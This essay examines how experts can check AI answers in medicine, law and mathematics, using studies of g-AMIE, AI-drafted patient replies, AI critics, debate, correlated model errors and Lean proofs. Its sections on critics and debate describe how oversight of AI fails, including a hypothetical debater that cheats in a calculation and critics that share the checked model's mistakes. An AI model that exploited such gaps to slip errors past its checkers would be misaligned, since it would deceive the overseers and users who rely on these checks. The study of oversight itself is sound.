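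Garfield's case is more encouraging, because its users often could not realistically hire a lawyer. The client in its first trial paid the firm about £400, while lawyers would have cost £1,500 to £3,000. She also paid £800 in court fees and less than £1,000 for the barrister. Julie Bishop, director of the Law Centres Network, told Law360 that the service would not suit people facing eviction. But she said that if it helps people who can manage by themselves, law centers have more time for those who need someone beside them.

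Insurers and governments can also pay for the checks. From early 2027, Counsel Health (2026) plans to provide care for chronic conditions at no out-of-pocket cost to eligible patients on Medicare, the public insurance program mainly for older Americans. Counsel already sells its service to private health plans and claims to save them $381 a year per member who uses it, based on care those members avoided. Everybody gains if the members didn't need that care, but if some of them did, the plan may save money, at least for a while, because a doctor wrongly reassured them.

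A health plan is still better placed than a patient to buy a credence good. It has thousands of cases to compare, it can see which members later ended up in the hospital, and it can afford to test the service on a few hundred planted errors before signing the contract.

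## How far can AI stretch an expert's time?

A health plan or chatbot company that pays for expert hours will want each hour to cover as many answers as possible. AI can help by collecting the facts before the expert looks at a case, pointing out likely mistakes, or putting an answer into a form a computer can check. The time saved depends on how long the expert used to spend on the tasks the AI takes over.

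### The AI asks, the physician decides

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes g-AMIE, an experimental Google AI that interviews patients without giving them any advice. One part asks about symptoms, medical history and medications, lists possible diagnoses, and then asks more questions to tell them apart. Another part screens every reply before the patient sees it and rewrites any that contain a personal diagnosis or recommendation. At the end, the system drafts a message to the patient and writes a note in the standard medical format: what the patient reported, any measurements, the likely diagnosis and the plan.

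A physician later opens the case and sees the transcript, the note and the draft message side by side. The physician can edit the note and the message, then either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation. In this *asynchronous review*, the physician checks the case after the AI has finished with the patient and before the patient gets any advice, so the physician and the patient don't need to be online at the same time.

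To test this, the researchers had actors play each of 60 invented cases three times, once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The human interviewers had to follow the same rule against giving advice and write their own notes. Twenty physicians with more experience then reviewed the cases without knowing who had done the interviews, and independent physicians rated the results.

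| | g-AMIE | Early-career physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews without individual advice | 90% | 72% | 92% |
| Correct diagnosis ranked first | 82% | 53% | 63% |
| Draft message accepted, with or without edits | 93% | 80% | 93% |
| Cases where the reviewer's edits improved the diagnosis | 7% | 20% | 17% |

The human groups had no training in this unusual procedure, and physicians in particular are used to giving advice as they go. The results in the table therefore reflect how well g-AMIE suits the procedure more than how good these clinicians are with patients.

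Reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 40% less physician time than a full consultation by text. This comparison is rough because the consultation times came from an earlier study. In the g-AMIE study itself, physicians took slightly longer to review g-AMIE's cases than the human interviewers' cases, probably because g-AMIE's notes were wordier.

The 40% saving is also measured against doing the whole consultation. Someone who checks a chatbot's answer never does the consultation, so an AI interview might not shorten that check, but it could make it better. The woman with the sore knee might not think to mention her water pill, but an interviewer that asks what else she takes would get it into the note. g-AMIE asked about 64% of the warning signs that examiners had listed for each case, while the two human groups asked about 40% and 52%.

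The physicians' edits to g-AMIE's notes improved the diagnosis in only 4 of 60 cases, made it worse in 13 and left it about the same in 43. The reviewers thought that 40% of the sections they read, across all three groups, needed clinically significant changes.

g-AMIE usually had the right diagnosis already, so there was little room for improvement. Many edits only shortened the notes, for instance by deleting the reasons for the diagnosis. The reviewers and the independent raters may also have sometimes disagreed about what a good note looks like. The reviewers did reliably remove details that the AI had made up, which is useful even if it leaves the diagnosis unchanged.

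*Enabling physician-centered oversight for AMIE* (Stutz and Harris, 2025) reports that, in interviews, the reviewing physicians called the work mentally demanding. So a physician who needs 40% less time per case may still not be able to review 67% more cases in a day.

### Twenty-four seconds a reply

Hospitals have more experience with a simpler kind of help, AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. In the New York City system described earlier, clinicians took a median of 331 seconds to respond with a draft and 355 seconds without one, according to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*.

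Clinicians saved 24 seconds when they used an AI draft, but they used only about one draft in five, so the saving is less than 5 seconds per draft shown. If they spend longer than that looking at each draft before deciding whether to use it, they lose time overall. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* reports that the AI also wrote drafts for the 80% of messages that got no reply. The 24-second figure may also be too high, because clinicians chose when to use a draft and may have done so mostly for easy messages.

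Dartmouth researchers studied how much editing such drafts need by analyzing 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care physicians (Dartmouth, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, July 2026). The AI's drafts were often too long, included irrelevant or wrong medical details, and failed to ask follow-up questions. In one case, a 32-year-old woman who took a drug for acid reflux complained of constant nausea. The AI suggested telling her that the drug might require some changes to her diet. Her physician deleted that and asked whether she could be pregnant.

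The researchers think editing a draft may take longer than writing a reply from scratch, but they have not yet measured the time, only the amount of editing. Tim Burdick, a family physician who worked on the study, says colleagues report saving about 25% of their time on shorter messages. He guesses that a draft won't help much unless physicians change less than 30% of it. Training the AI on individual physicians' writing styles reduced the editing by 26%.

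*A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo et al., 2025) covered 23 studies, seven of them in working clinics. It found no statistically significant change in the time clinicians took to reply, and in one study clinicians spent longer reading. Yet clinicians often felt that the drafts saved them time, and in one study they reported less exhaustion. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu et al., 2026) covered 35 studies of AI drafts and found inconsistent time savings, with nearly every draft needing edits. The two reviews share several authors and presumably many studies, so the second adds less new evidence than its 35 studies suggest.

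The clinics in the first review all used GPT-4, and current models surely write better drafts. But a better draft mostly saves typing, because the physician still has to read the message, perhaps look up the patient's record, and decide what the patient should do. g-AMIE seems to save more time because it takes over the interview, which is a large part of a consultation.

### A second AI that looks for mistakes

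An expert might also work faster or miss less if another AI had already checked the answer for errors. Suppose a chatbot tells the woman that she can take ibuprofen with food, and a second AI flags that ibuprofen can injure the kidneys of someone taking lisinopril and a water pill. A physician could confirm this risk in seconds but might have overlooked it without the warning.

OpenAI tried this on computer code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to write critiques. Contractors put subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each one, so the researchers had known errors to test with. CriticGPT caught many more of these bugs than experienced human reviewers, who spent a median of about 50 minutes on each piece of code.

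The critic also reported bugs that didn't exist. When reviewers edited its critiques, they caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and made fewer false reports. They often deleted the critic's comments but less often added their own, so they would probably miss any bug that the critic missed.

OpenAI then ran the critic on training data that a first person had rated "flawless". When the critic claimed to have found a problem, human reviewers agreed 24% of the time that the problem seriously lowered the rating. Without a critique, a second reviewer rated "flawless" answers that poorly only 6% of the time. Reviewers were therefore about four times as likely to find a serious problem when the critic raised an objection, but roughly three-quarters of its objections didn't lead to such a finding.

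False objections use up expert time. In the running example, experts have 1,667 hours, check 50,000 answers and catch 600 errors. Suppose a critic increases their detection rate from 60% to 80%, but also raises a false objection to half of the correct answers, and each false objection takes 30 seconds to dismiss. In the same hours, the experts would check about 44,500 answers and catch about 710 errors. If they spent more than about 41 seconds on false objections per correct answer, averaged over all correct answers, they would catch fewer errors with the critic than without it.

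Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when a critic helps weaker AIs judge answers to code and logic problems. The critic helped in three of the five pairings. In those, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tested the critic's claims instead of just repeating them. A single critique brought most of the benefit, and further argument between the two sides added nothing measurable. If the same is true of human experts, they could get most of the benefit from reading one objection, which takes much less time than reading a whole argument.

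### Two AIs argue before a judge

Other researchers hope that hearing AIs argue will help people judge answers from an AI that knows more than they do. In *debate*, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AIs defend opposite answers and a human judge picks the winner. They hope that a lie is harder to defend than to expose, so that an honest AI will usually win even if the judge couldn't have found the answer alone. In a checking service, debate might let a general physician, or even the user, settle some questions that now need a specialist.

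In theory, debate can save an enormous amount of the judge's time. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, consider an answer that depends on a long calculation. One AI writes down the result of every step, and the other points to a step that it says is wrong. The judge checks only that step. If the first AI was honest, there is no bad step to point to. If it cheated, at least one step must be wrong, and a capable opponent will find it. For a calculation with S simple logical steps, the judge has to read at most

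$$\log_2 S + 3 \text{ bits}$$

Identifying the disputed step takes a number of bits equal to the base-2 logarithm of the number of steps, and three more bits give that step's result and its two inputs. For a calculation with a million steps, the total is about 23 bits, and doubling the length adds one more.

The proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited ability and that every step of the calculation has a definite right result. Advice about ibuprofen doesn't meet the second assumption, because two honest physicians could agree on every fact and still disagree about whether a few weeks of pain relief are worth the risk.

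Experiments with people show smaller benefits. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) asked 507 people to choose between true and false statements about little-known scientific and technical developments. The participants were selected so that about half started with a wrong idea of the general topic. People who read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 went from 41.3% correct to 57.6%. People who instead questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for the true statement half the time and the false one otherwise, went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

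Guessing would have scored 50%, so 57.6% isn't much for someone deciding about a drug. Judging from the percentages, the debate group also had only about 90 people and the adviser group about 80, so the nine-point gap between their final scores could be chance. Combining several people's votes, with more weight for confident ones, raised accuracy to 65.3%. People rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 for 28% of judgments, and three quarters of those were right.

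*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that people judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately after a debate than after hearing from one AI adviser. Replacing the human judge with a weaker AI is less promising. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, debate made GPT-5.2 a better judge but did not significantly help most of the other models, and it made one small model much worse.

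An adviser that argues for the wrong answer half the time is also easier to outperform than a real chatbot, which is usually right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) set a harder test in *Confirmation Bias*. They gave 106 freelancers 48 questions each on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants saw GPT-4's answer, which was right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Half also got a list of research questions that the AI had written to help them check its answer.

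Participants given GPT-4's list of suggested research questions got 73% right, and those without it got 74%. Participants spent roughly 1,700 hours on research in total, and they would have done at least as well by accepting every answer. Their research made them more confident in the AI when it was wrong. "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct," one of them wrote after finding nothing that contradicted a wrong answer. Where GPT-4 had answered incorrectly, experts judged only 39% of its suggested questions likely to lead a layperson toward the right answer.

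Debate might have done better here, since an opponent would have argued for the other answer. But GPT-4 is an old model, and as chatbots improve, simply accepting their answers becomes harder to beat.

### When both AIs miss it

A critic is useful only if it notices what the first AI got wrong. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often it won't. Suppose one AI accepts a share p₁ of false claims, another accepts a share p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Then the share of false claims that both accept is

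$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\,\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from the two AIs' tendency to make the same mistakes. The table shows the result if one AI accepts 10% of false claims and the other 5%.

| Correlation between their errors | False claims both accept, out of 10,000 | Share of the better AI's errors that the other one catches |
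|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 90% |
| 0.25 | 213 | 57% |
| As high as possible (0.69) | 500 | 0% |

Across pairs of 15 freely downloadable models, the correlation between the two models' answers was about 0.25. Choosing a critic from a different model family lowered the correlation but barely changed how often both models accepted a false claim. That rate fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with one method of reading the models' internal signals and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. A more accurate critic would help more than one that is merely from a different family.

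However, more accurate models share more of their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. The overlap was greater for more accurate models, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend. So as AIs improve, they make fewer mistakes, but a critic of similar quality may catch a smaller share of those that remain.

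Using a different kind of AI may not help either. The "decision models" that were good at predicting their own errors on medical exams can also grade written work, but *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that ordinary language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors.

Some of this overlap surely comes from similar training data. But two AIs can also make the same mistake because they lack the same information. If the woman's conversation never mentions a water pill, a second AI that reads it can't object to the combination. It could ask what else she takes, which is why a good interview and a good critic work better together than either does alone.

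An error that both AIs make may also be harder for the expert to catch. A physician who reads that a second AI found no problems has one more reason to approve the answer quickly.

### Seventeen million lines of proof

In mathematics, a computer can do nearly all of the checking. In Lean, a programming language for proofs, a person or an AI writes a precise claim and a proof, and the software checks whether each step follows. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura (2025), introduces it with a small theorem about odd numbers, giving first a correct proof and then an incorrect one. Lean rejects the incorrect one, regardless of how convincing it looks or who wrote it.

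OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model in October 2026 and withdrew three the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch (*OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*, October 2026). About 45% of the 722 manuscripts came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project (*...and the proof is checked in Lean*, November 2026).

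That leaves about 400 for mathematicians to check by reading. At ten hours each, which is only a guess, this would take 4,000 hours, or about two years of one person's work. As with AI-written Community Notes, the AI can produce far more than people have time to judge. The computer does most of the checking for the other 325 or so. It would catch a sign error in a proof, unless the claim itself contained the same error.

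A month later, Lean checked a much larger proof. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reported that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's AI, Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The proof was 17 million lines long, and Lean's community certified it as correct the day after its release, following several independent checks, according to *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, November 2026). Someone reading a line a second for eight hours a day would need about 590 days to read it all.

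People still have to check that the formal claim means what its author says it means. Lean can check that a proof proves the claim in the file, but it can't check whether that claim is the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis is that the zeros of a certain function, apart from some well-known ones, all have a real part of one half. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had already written a formal version of the hypothesis for Lean's mathematical library, so mathematicians could study the wording before anyone had a proof.

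Such wording can mislead. For example, Lean's library defines 1 divided by 0 as 0, so a familiar-looking formula may mean something unexpected where a denominator is zero. A proof might also rely on an extra assumption, although Lean can list a proof's assumptions automatically.

Checking the claim takes the same time however long the proof is. A proof of 76,000 lines appeared five days after the first version, and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed both by computer in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). The shorter proof is much easier to study, but someone who only wants to know whether the hypothesis is true has to read the same few lines either way.

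### Why advice has no Lean

Nobody can write "this woman can safely take ibuprofen for a few weeks" as a claim that Lean could prove. Whether it is true depends on her body, on studies of other people, and on how much risk is acceptable to reduce her knee pain.

A company could write a medical guideline as formal rules and have a computer prove that an answer follows from the rules and the patient's list of drugs. That would catch some mistakes. But if the list left out the water pill, the computer might still prove "yes, with food" correct. An expert would still have to check that the rules were sound and the list was complete, and in this patient's case the danger comes from the incomplete list.

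Software can't fully check legal advice either. It can recalculate the interest on an unpaid invoice, but it can't prove that a judge will find a contract term reasonable. Tax is closer to mathematics because much of a return follows from fixed rules and figures, but someone still has to decide whether a trip to Lisbon was for business.

Software can sometimes check parts of an answer even when it can't check the whole answer. A service could have software check those parts and show the expert only the rest. How much time this saves depends on how long the expert needs to check what remains.

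### Six seconds out of two minutes

Suppose AI can't help with a share s of the time a check takes, and makes the rest k times as fast. The number of checks an expert can do per hour then rises by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{s + (1-s)/k} \;\le\; \frac{1}{s}$$

If s is the share of an expert's checking time that AI can't shorten, the expert can become at most 1/s times as fast, however fast the AI is. This is Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to work out how much a program gains from extra processors. For example, if a physician needs 30 seconds of a two-minute check to read the question and make a decision, s is a quarter, and AI can make that physician at most four times as fast.

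The table applies the limit to the running example, in which experts have time to check 5% of a million answers and catch 60% of the errors they see. It assumes the AI does its part instantly.

| Share of each check that AI can't shorten | Time left per check | Answers checked | Errors reaching users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 120 seconds | 5% | 19,400 |
| 60% | 72 seconds | 8.3% | 19,000 |
| 25% | 30 seconds | 20% | 17,600 |
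| 10% | 12 seconds | 50% | 14,000 |
| 5% | 6 seconds | 100% | 8,000 |

The second row applies the 40% time saving from the g-AMIE study, generously assuming it carries over to checking chatbot answers. With that saving, the experts prevent only 400 more errors out of 20,000. To check every answer, they would have to do their part of each check in six seconds, barely enough time to read the question.

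A 40% saving in expert time would still be useful, since it is equivalent to hiring two thirds more experts. If the number of answers grows by 30% a year, the saving would keep coverage from falling below today's level for almost two years. It would also prevent more errors at a service that chooses well which answers to check. With the triage example's 0.90-AUROC selector, the faster experts would see 64% of the errors instead of 53%, and about 12,400 errors would reach users instead of 13,700. The saving would therefore prevent about 1,300 errors, compared with 400 without such a selector.

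These gains disappear if experts check less carefully when an AI has prepared the case. At 8.3% coverage, experts who detect 36% of errors catch no more in total than they did at 5% coverage with a 60% detection rate. In the patient-message simulation, the 20 physicians who reviewed AI-drafted replies caught about a third of the faulty ones. Nobody knows how many errors they would have made writing the replies themselves, but a service that measures only time saved would not notice if its experts had started missing this many errors.

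## What is an expert's check worth when the AI is better than the expert?

An expert who checks an AI's answer can also make it worse. This was a small worry when physicians clearly knew more than chatbots, but in several studies published in 2026, the AI did as well as physicians or better. If physicians get a question wrong more often than the AI, letting them overrule it could add more errors than it removes.

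### Seventy-six emergency patients

In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) compared OpenAI's o1 model with two senior physicians, using the records of 76 randomly selected emergency room patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The model and the physicians listed possible diagnoses at three points in each patient's visit. Two other physicians scored the lists without knowing who had written them, and when asked to guess, they usually said they couldn't tell. The table gives the share of cases in which a list included the right diagnosis or something very close.

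| Point in the visit | AI | First physician | Second physician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | 67% | 55% | 50% |
| Seen by the emergency physician | 72% | 62% | 53% |
| Admission to the hospital | 82% | 79% | 70% |

o1's lead was widest when patients arrived and the least information was available. By the time they were admitted, it was ahead of the better physician by only two patients. But o1 dates from 2024 and current models are much stronger, so the gap is probably wider today.

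The comparison covers only part of an emergency physician's job. It used only text, so nobody could look at the patient. Emergency decisions also often depend less on the exact diagnosis than on who needs treatment first and who can go home. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield points out that the paper doesn't analyze where, or for whom, the model fails. A service would need to know this to send its experts the right cases.

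*Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues, 2026) describes MIRA, an AI system that interviews a patient, orders tests, makes a diagnosis and prescribes treatment inside a simulated hospital record system. A second AI played the patient, answering from a real patient's notes. On 311 cases, MIRA got the diagnosis right 87.8% of the time, compared with 78.1% for four board-certified physicians.

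However, every patient had one of only eight diseases, and the researchers left out cases whose records lacked the information needed for a diagnosis. MIRA ordered about 51% of the blood tests that the real hospital had run, while the physicians ordered 28%, which may explain part of its lead. A physician who reviewed MIRA's prescriptions for 56 patients found no dangerous drug interactions and no doses unsuited to the patient's kidneys. By the rule of three, though, 56 cases without such an error rule out only error rates above about 5%.

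*Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (Liévin, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) compared AMIE, the Google research system behind g-AMIE, with 21 primary care physicians on 100 scripted cases. Actors played the patients by text chat over three visits. Specialists judged AMIE's overall plan appropriate after 95% of first visits and the physicians' plan after 72%. The cases followed British guidelines, which the physicians could look up but may not have known well because they worked in Canada and India. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Two AI models demonstrate their potential for patient management* (2026), Alfonso Valencia of the Barcelona Supercomputing Center says that following guidelines closely may not be an advantage with real patients, who often need some flexibility.

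The results were closer with real patients. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), AMIE interviewed 100 people up to five days before an urgent care appointment at a Beth Israel Deaconess clinic. Physicians then compared AMIE's diagnoses and plans with those of the clinicians who saw the patients, without knowing which were which. They rated the two about equal overall, with no significant difference in safety, but rated the clinicians' plans more practical and more cost-effective.

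The clinicians had an advantage in this comparison because they could read the medical record, examine patients who came in person and read AMIE's interview, while AMIE had only the chat. However, in 16 of the 60 cases where clinicians returned a survey, they said they hadn't had a chance to read the interview before the visit. The study also left out pregnant patients, emergencies and mental health problems. All the real patients in this research, including the ones behind MIRA's simulated chats, came from Beth Israel Deaconess, so the results may not carry over to other hospitals.

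### Twelve errors removed, ten added

Suppose an AI gives 1,000 answers and 2% are wrong. An expert checks them all, corrects 60% of the wrong answers and mistakenly changes 1% of the right ones to wrong ones. The check removes 12 errors but adds about 10, so users end up with about 18 wrong answers instead of 20.

In general, let p be the AI's error rate, r the share of wrong answers that the expert corrects, and s the share of right answers that the expert spoils. Out of N answers,

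$$\text{net errors removed} = N\,\bigl[\,p\,r - (1-p)\,s\,\bigr]$$

The check reduces errors only if p exceeds s/(r + s), which is 1.6% in this example. The table keeps r at 60% and s at 1% and changes only the AI.

| AI's error rate | Wrong before the check | Corrected | Spoiled | Wrong after the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 30 | 9.5 | 29.5 |
| 2% | 20 | 12 | 9.8 | 17.8 |
| 1% | 10 | 6 | 9.9 | 13.9 |
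| 0.2% | 2 | 1.2 | 10 | 10.8 |

In the running example of a million answers, 8,000 errors remained after experts checked every answer. If the experts also turn 1% of the right answers into wrong ones, 17,800 errors remain, and the experts spend about 15 hours for each one-error reduction in the total.

The 1% is a guess, and experts who approve nearly everything may spoil much less. But in the g-AMIE study, physicians' edits made the diagnosis worse more often than better. Brodeur and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which physicians solved written cases with or without GPT-4. On six diagnostic cases, physicians with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, barely above the 74% of physicians without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

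On five treatment cases, physicians scored 34% without GPT-4 and 41% with it, while GPT-4 alone scored 42%. Xing thinks the physicians using GPT-4 may have deferred to it instead of thinking for themselves. A physician who either ignores good advice or follows all advice is a poor checker. But these physicians were solving cases rather than checking answers, so the scores are only indirect evidence about checking.

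An expert who is less accurate than the AI overall can still be useful, depending on how often the expert is right when overruling it. In the emergency study, the AI was right in 67% of cases when patients arrived, and the better physician in 55%. If their mistakes were unrelated, the physician would have been right and the AI wrong in 18% of cases, and someone who always knew which of them to believe would have been right in 85%. The real gain would be smaller, because hard cases are probably hard for both and nobody always knows which of them to believe.

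A service can measure how well its experts choose by rechecking only the answers they changed. At a 2% AI error rate, the expert in the example corrects about 12 wrong answers per 1,000 and makes about 10 right answers wrong. At 0.2%, only about one in nine of these changes is an improvement. Other experts could compare the two versions of each changed answer without knowing which came from the AI. They won't always agree, since the two raters in the emergency study gave the same score only 54% of the time.

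A count of errors also weights them all equally. At a 0.2% error rate, the check still does more good than harm if the errors it removes are at least eight times as harmful as the ones it adds. This is quite possible if experts mostly spoil answers by being too cautious and sending people to appointments they don't need, but occasionally catch a fatal dose.

### What does the expert know that the AI doesn't?

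A patient's own physician may know things that aren't in the chat. Brodeur and colleagues think AMIE's lack of context is probably one reason its plans were less practical. A physician who has treated the woman with the sore knee for years may know that she won't drive across town for a blood test.

The best reply is that the AI could get the same facts from the patient's medical record or by asking her. But an expert who doesn't know her and spends two minutes reading the chat knows nothing about her that the AI doesn't. This argument supports a check by someone who knows the patient or can question her, but gives little support to the remote check that would be easiest to scale.

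The expert may also make different mistakes from the AI. In the clinic study, a physician watched each conversation live. The physicians never had to stop a conversation, but one corrected AMIE for treating a past operation as upcoming. Few physicians would make that mistake or miss it. If the AI's errors are often of this kind, even a physician who is worse than the AI at diagnosis can catch them quickly.

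Many errors are not of this kind. MIRA and the physicians both did relatively badly on pneumonia and urinary infections. A physician may also be the wrong expert for the question. Liévin and colleagues gave AMIE and primary care physicians pharmacist-reviewed multiple-choice questions about drugs. On the harder ones, physicians with access to the drug's label got 48% right, and AMIE got 58%. The researchers had selected questions that were hard for an AI without the label, so these scores are weak evidence about everyday practice. Still, the woman asking about ibuprofen might get a better check from a pharmacist than from a physician.

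### Who answers for the mistake?

Even if the expert adds no knowledge, their check makes someone accountable, because a licensed person can be sued, lose their license or be made to explain the decision. Aldo Faisal of Imperial College London told the Science Media Centre that a consumer chatbot has "no liability when it's wrong". Utah's medical board likewise wanted a clinician to assess every refill.

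The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes a *moral crumple zone*, in which a human operator takes the blame when an automated system fails, even though they had little control over it. This protects the system and the company behind it, as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. A physician who approves a thousand AI answers a day is in much the same position. The company can say that a doctor approved the answer, while the user gets advice that nobody had time to read properly.

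Supporters of review can fairly reply that this is an argument against sham review. A company could give its experts enough time, let them reject answers without a penalty and publish how many planted errors they catch. But if the main purpose is to compensate people who are harmed, it seems better for the company to accept liability directly, as Garfield AI does, whether or not anyone read the answer. Regulators could still require a named professional to answer for the whole system and have the power to shut it off.

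People also need a way to appeal when they think the AI has treated them wrongly. If 1% of users in the running example appealed and each appeal took ten minutes, experts would need 1,667 hours, the same as for two-minute checks of a random 5% of answers. Appealed answers should contain more errors than random ones, because the users have a reason to object. Appeals work best when the AI refuses something, such as a refill or a tax deduction, because people rarely appeal answers in their favor.

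### A thousand people wait

Reviewing every answer in advance also makes everyone wait, including the people whose answers were right. At a 2% error rate, the expert in the example removes about two errors on balance while 1,000 people wait. If the delay harms even one in 450 of them as badly as a typical wrong answer would, the review does no good overall. Brodeur and colleagues argue in favor of using AI more that delay and lack of access already harm patients.

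A service can still give some advice without waiting for an expert's approval. It can tell someone with chest pain to call an ambulance at once. It can tell the woman with the sore knee not to take ibuprofen until a pharmacist has replied, which may mean a painful night but protects her kidneys. This is the best answer to the objection about delay, but it works only if the person can wait safely. Someone who has run out of blood pressure pills may not be able to, and then the service has to compare the risk of a wrong answer with the risk of no medicine.

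### Nineteen endoscopists in Poland

The calculations above treat the expert's skill as fixed, but it may fade when an AI does part of the work. The best-known evidence is a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning. Four Polish centers introduced an AI that helps doctors spot growths in the bowel during a colonoscopy. The researchers looked only at colonoscopies that the doctors did *without* the AI, in the three months before it arrived and the three months after.

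The 19 doctors were all experienced. Before the AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer) in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. Afterward, they did so in 22.4% of 648. The drop of 6 percentage points is about a fifth of the original rate, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points.

This result is worrying, but the study's design was weak. It didn't randomly assign doctors to work with the AI, so the patients may have differed between the two periods, or detection may have been falling anyway. Each period lasted only three months, so the season could also have affected detection. The review found no other study that directly tested whether clinicians lose skill after working with AI.

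Even if the AI caused the drop, three months seems a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have got used to waiting for the AI to point things out, and so searched less actively without it. That might be easier to reverse, but it would be just as bad for a service that relies on them to notice what the AI missed. If the share of errors that experts correct fell by the same fifth, from 60% to 47%, they would correct about 9.5 wrong answers in the example with 1,000 answers and spoil 9.8 correct ones, so the check would do slightly more harm than good. Nobody has shown such a drop in people who check text.

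### Fewer beginners, fewer checkers

AI might also reduce the number of people who become experts. Gan distinguishes *execution*, producing a first version of something, from *evaluation*, judging whether it is right. Junior lawyers learn what a good contract needs by drafting contracts and getting some of them wrong. If an AI writes the drafts, a firm may hire fewer juniors, and the ones it hires get less practice. Years later, there would be fewer senior lawyers, and they might be worse at judging contracts.

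The timing follows from simple bookkeeping:

$$S_{t+1} = (1-\delta)\,S_t + \mu\,N_{t-L}$$

S is the number of senior experts, δ is the share who leave each year, N is the number of beginners, L is the years they take to become senior, and μ converts beginners into new seniors. Suppose a profession starts taking on 20% fewer beginners, who need ten years to become senior. The number of seniors stays the same for ten years, then starts to fall toward a level 20% lower. If 3.3% leave each year, as in Gan's illustration, half of that fall takes another 21 years, so the profession would have about 10% fewer seniors three decades from now. This is slow compared with a review load that grows by 30% a year. If the Polish result holds up, a loss of skill among today's experts would come much sooner.

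Gan acknowledges that no data can yet test the delayed part of the argument. The evidence on whether companies already hire fewer beginners because of AI is mixed. Gan cites a 2025 study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, which found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in AI-exposed occupations fell by 16% relative to other workers after late 2022. Another 2025 study, by Hosseini and Lichtinger, examined the résumés of about 65 million American workers. At firms that advertised for people to introduce generative AI, junior employment fell by about 9% relative to other firms within six quarters, mainly because the firms hired more slowly. Senior employment showed no similar drop.

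Lambert and Schindler found in 2026 that the apparent effect of AI on hiring shrinks sharply, and often disappears, once they account for which jobs people can do from home. Gan found no sign that young workers in execution-heavy or AI-exposed occupations had become less likely to have a job, although that test misses people who were never hired into those occupations. White-collar occupations that involve more execution have grown more slowly since at least 2012, so generative AI can't have started that trend.

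Medicine is probably less exposed than law or accounting. Hospitals have to give new doctors years of supervised practice before they can work alone, whereas a law firm can stop hiring juniors if it no longer needs their drafts. People may also be able to learn to judge answers without first learning to produce them. A trainee who reviews a thousand AI answers and then learns which were wrong might become a better checker than one who writes a hundred answers from scratch.

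A service can give its experts some practice by having them answer a few questions before they see the AI's answers. If a check takes two minutes and an unaided answer takes five, doing this for one case in ten adds 15% to the experts' time. The service also gets a regular estimate of how often its experts are right when the AI is wrong.
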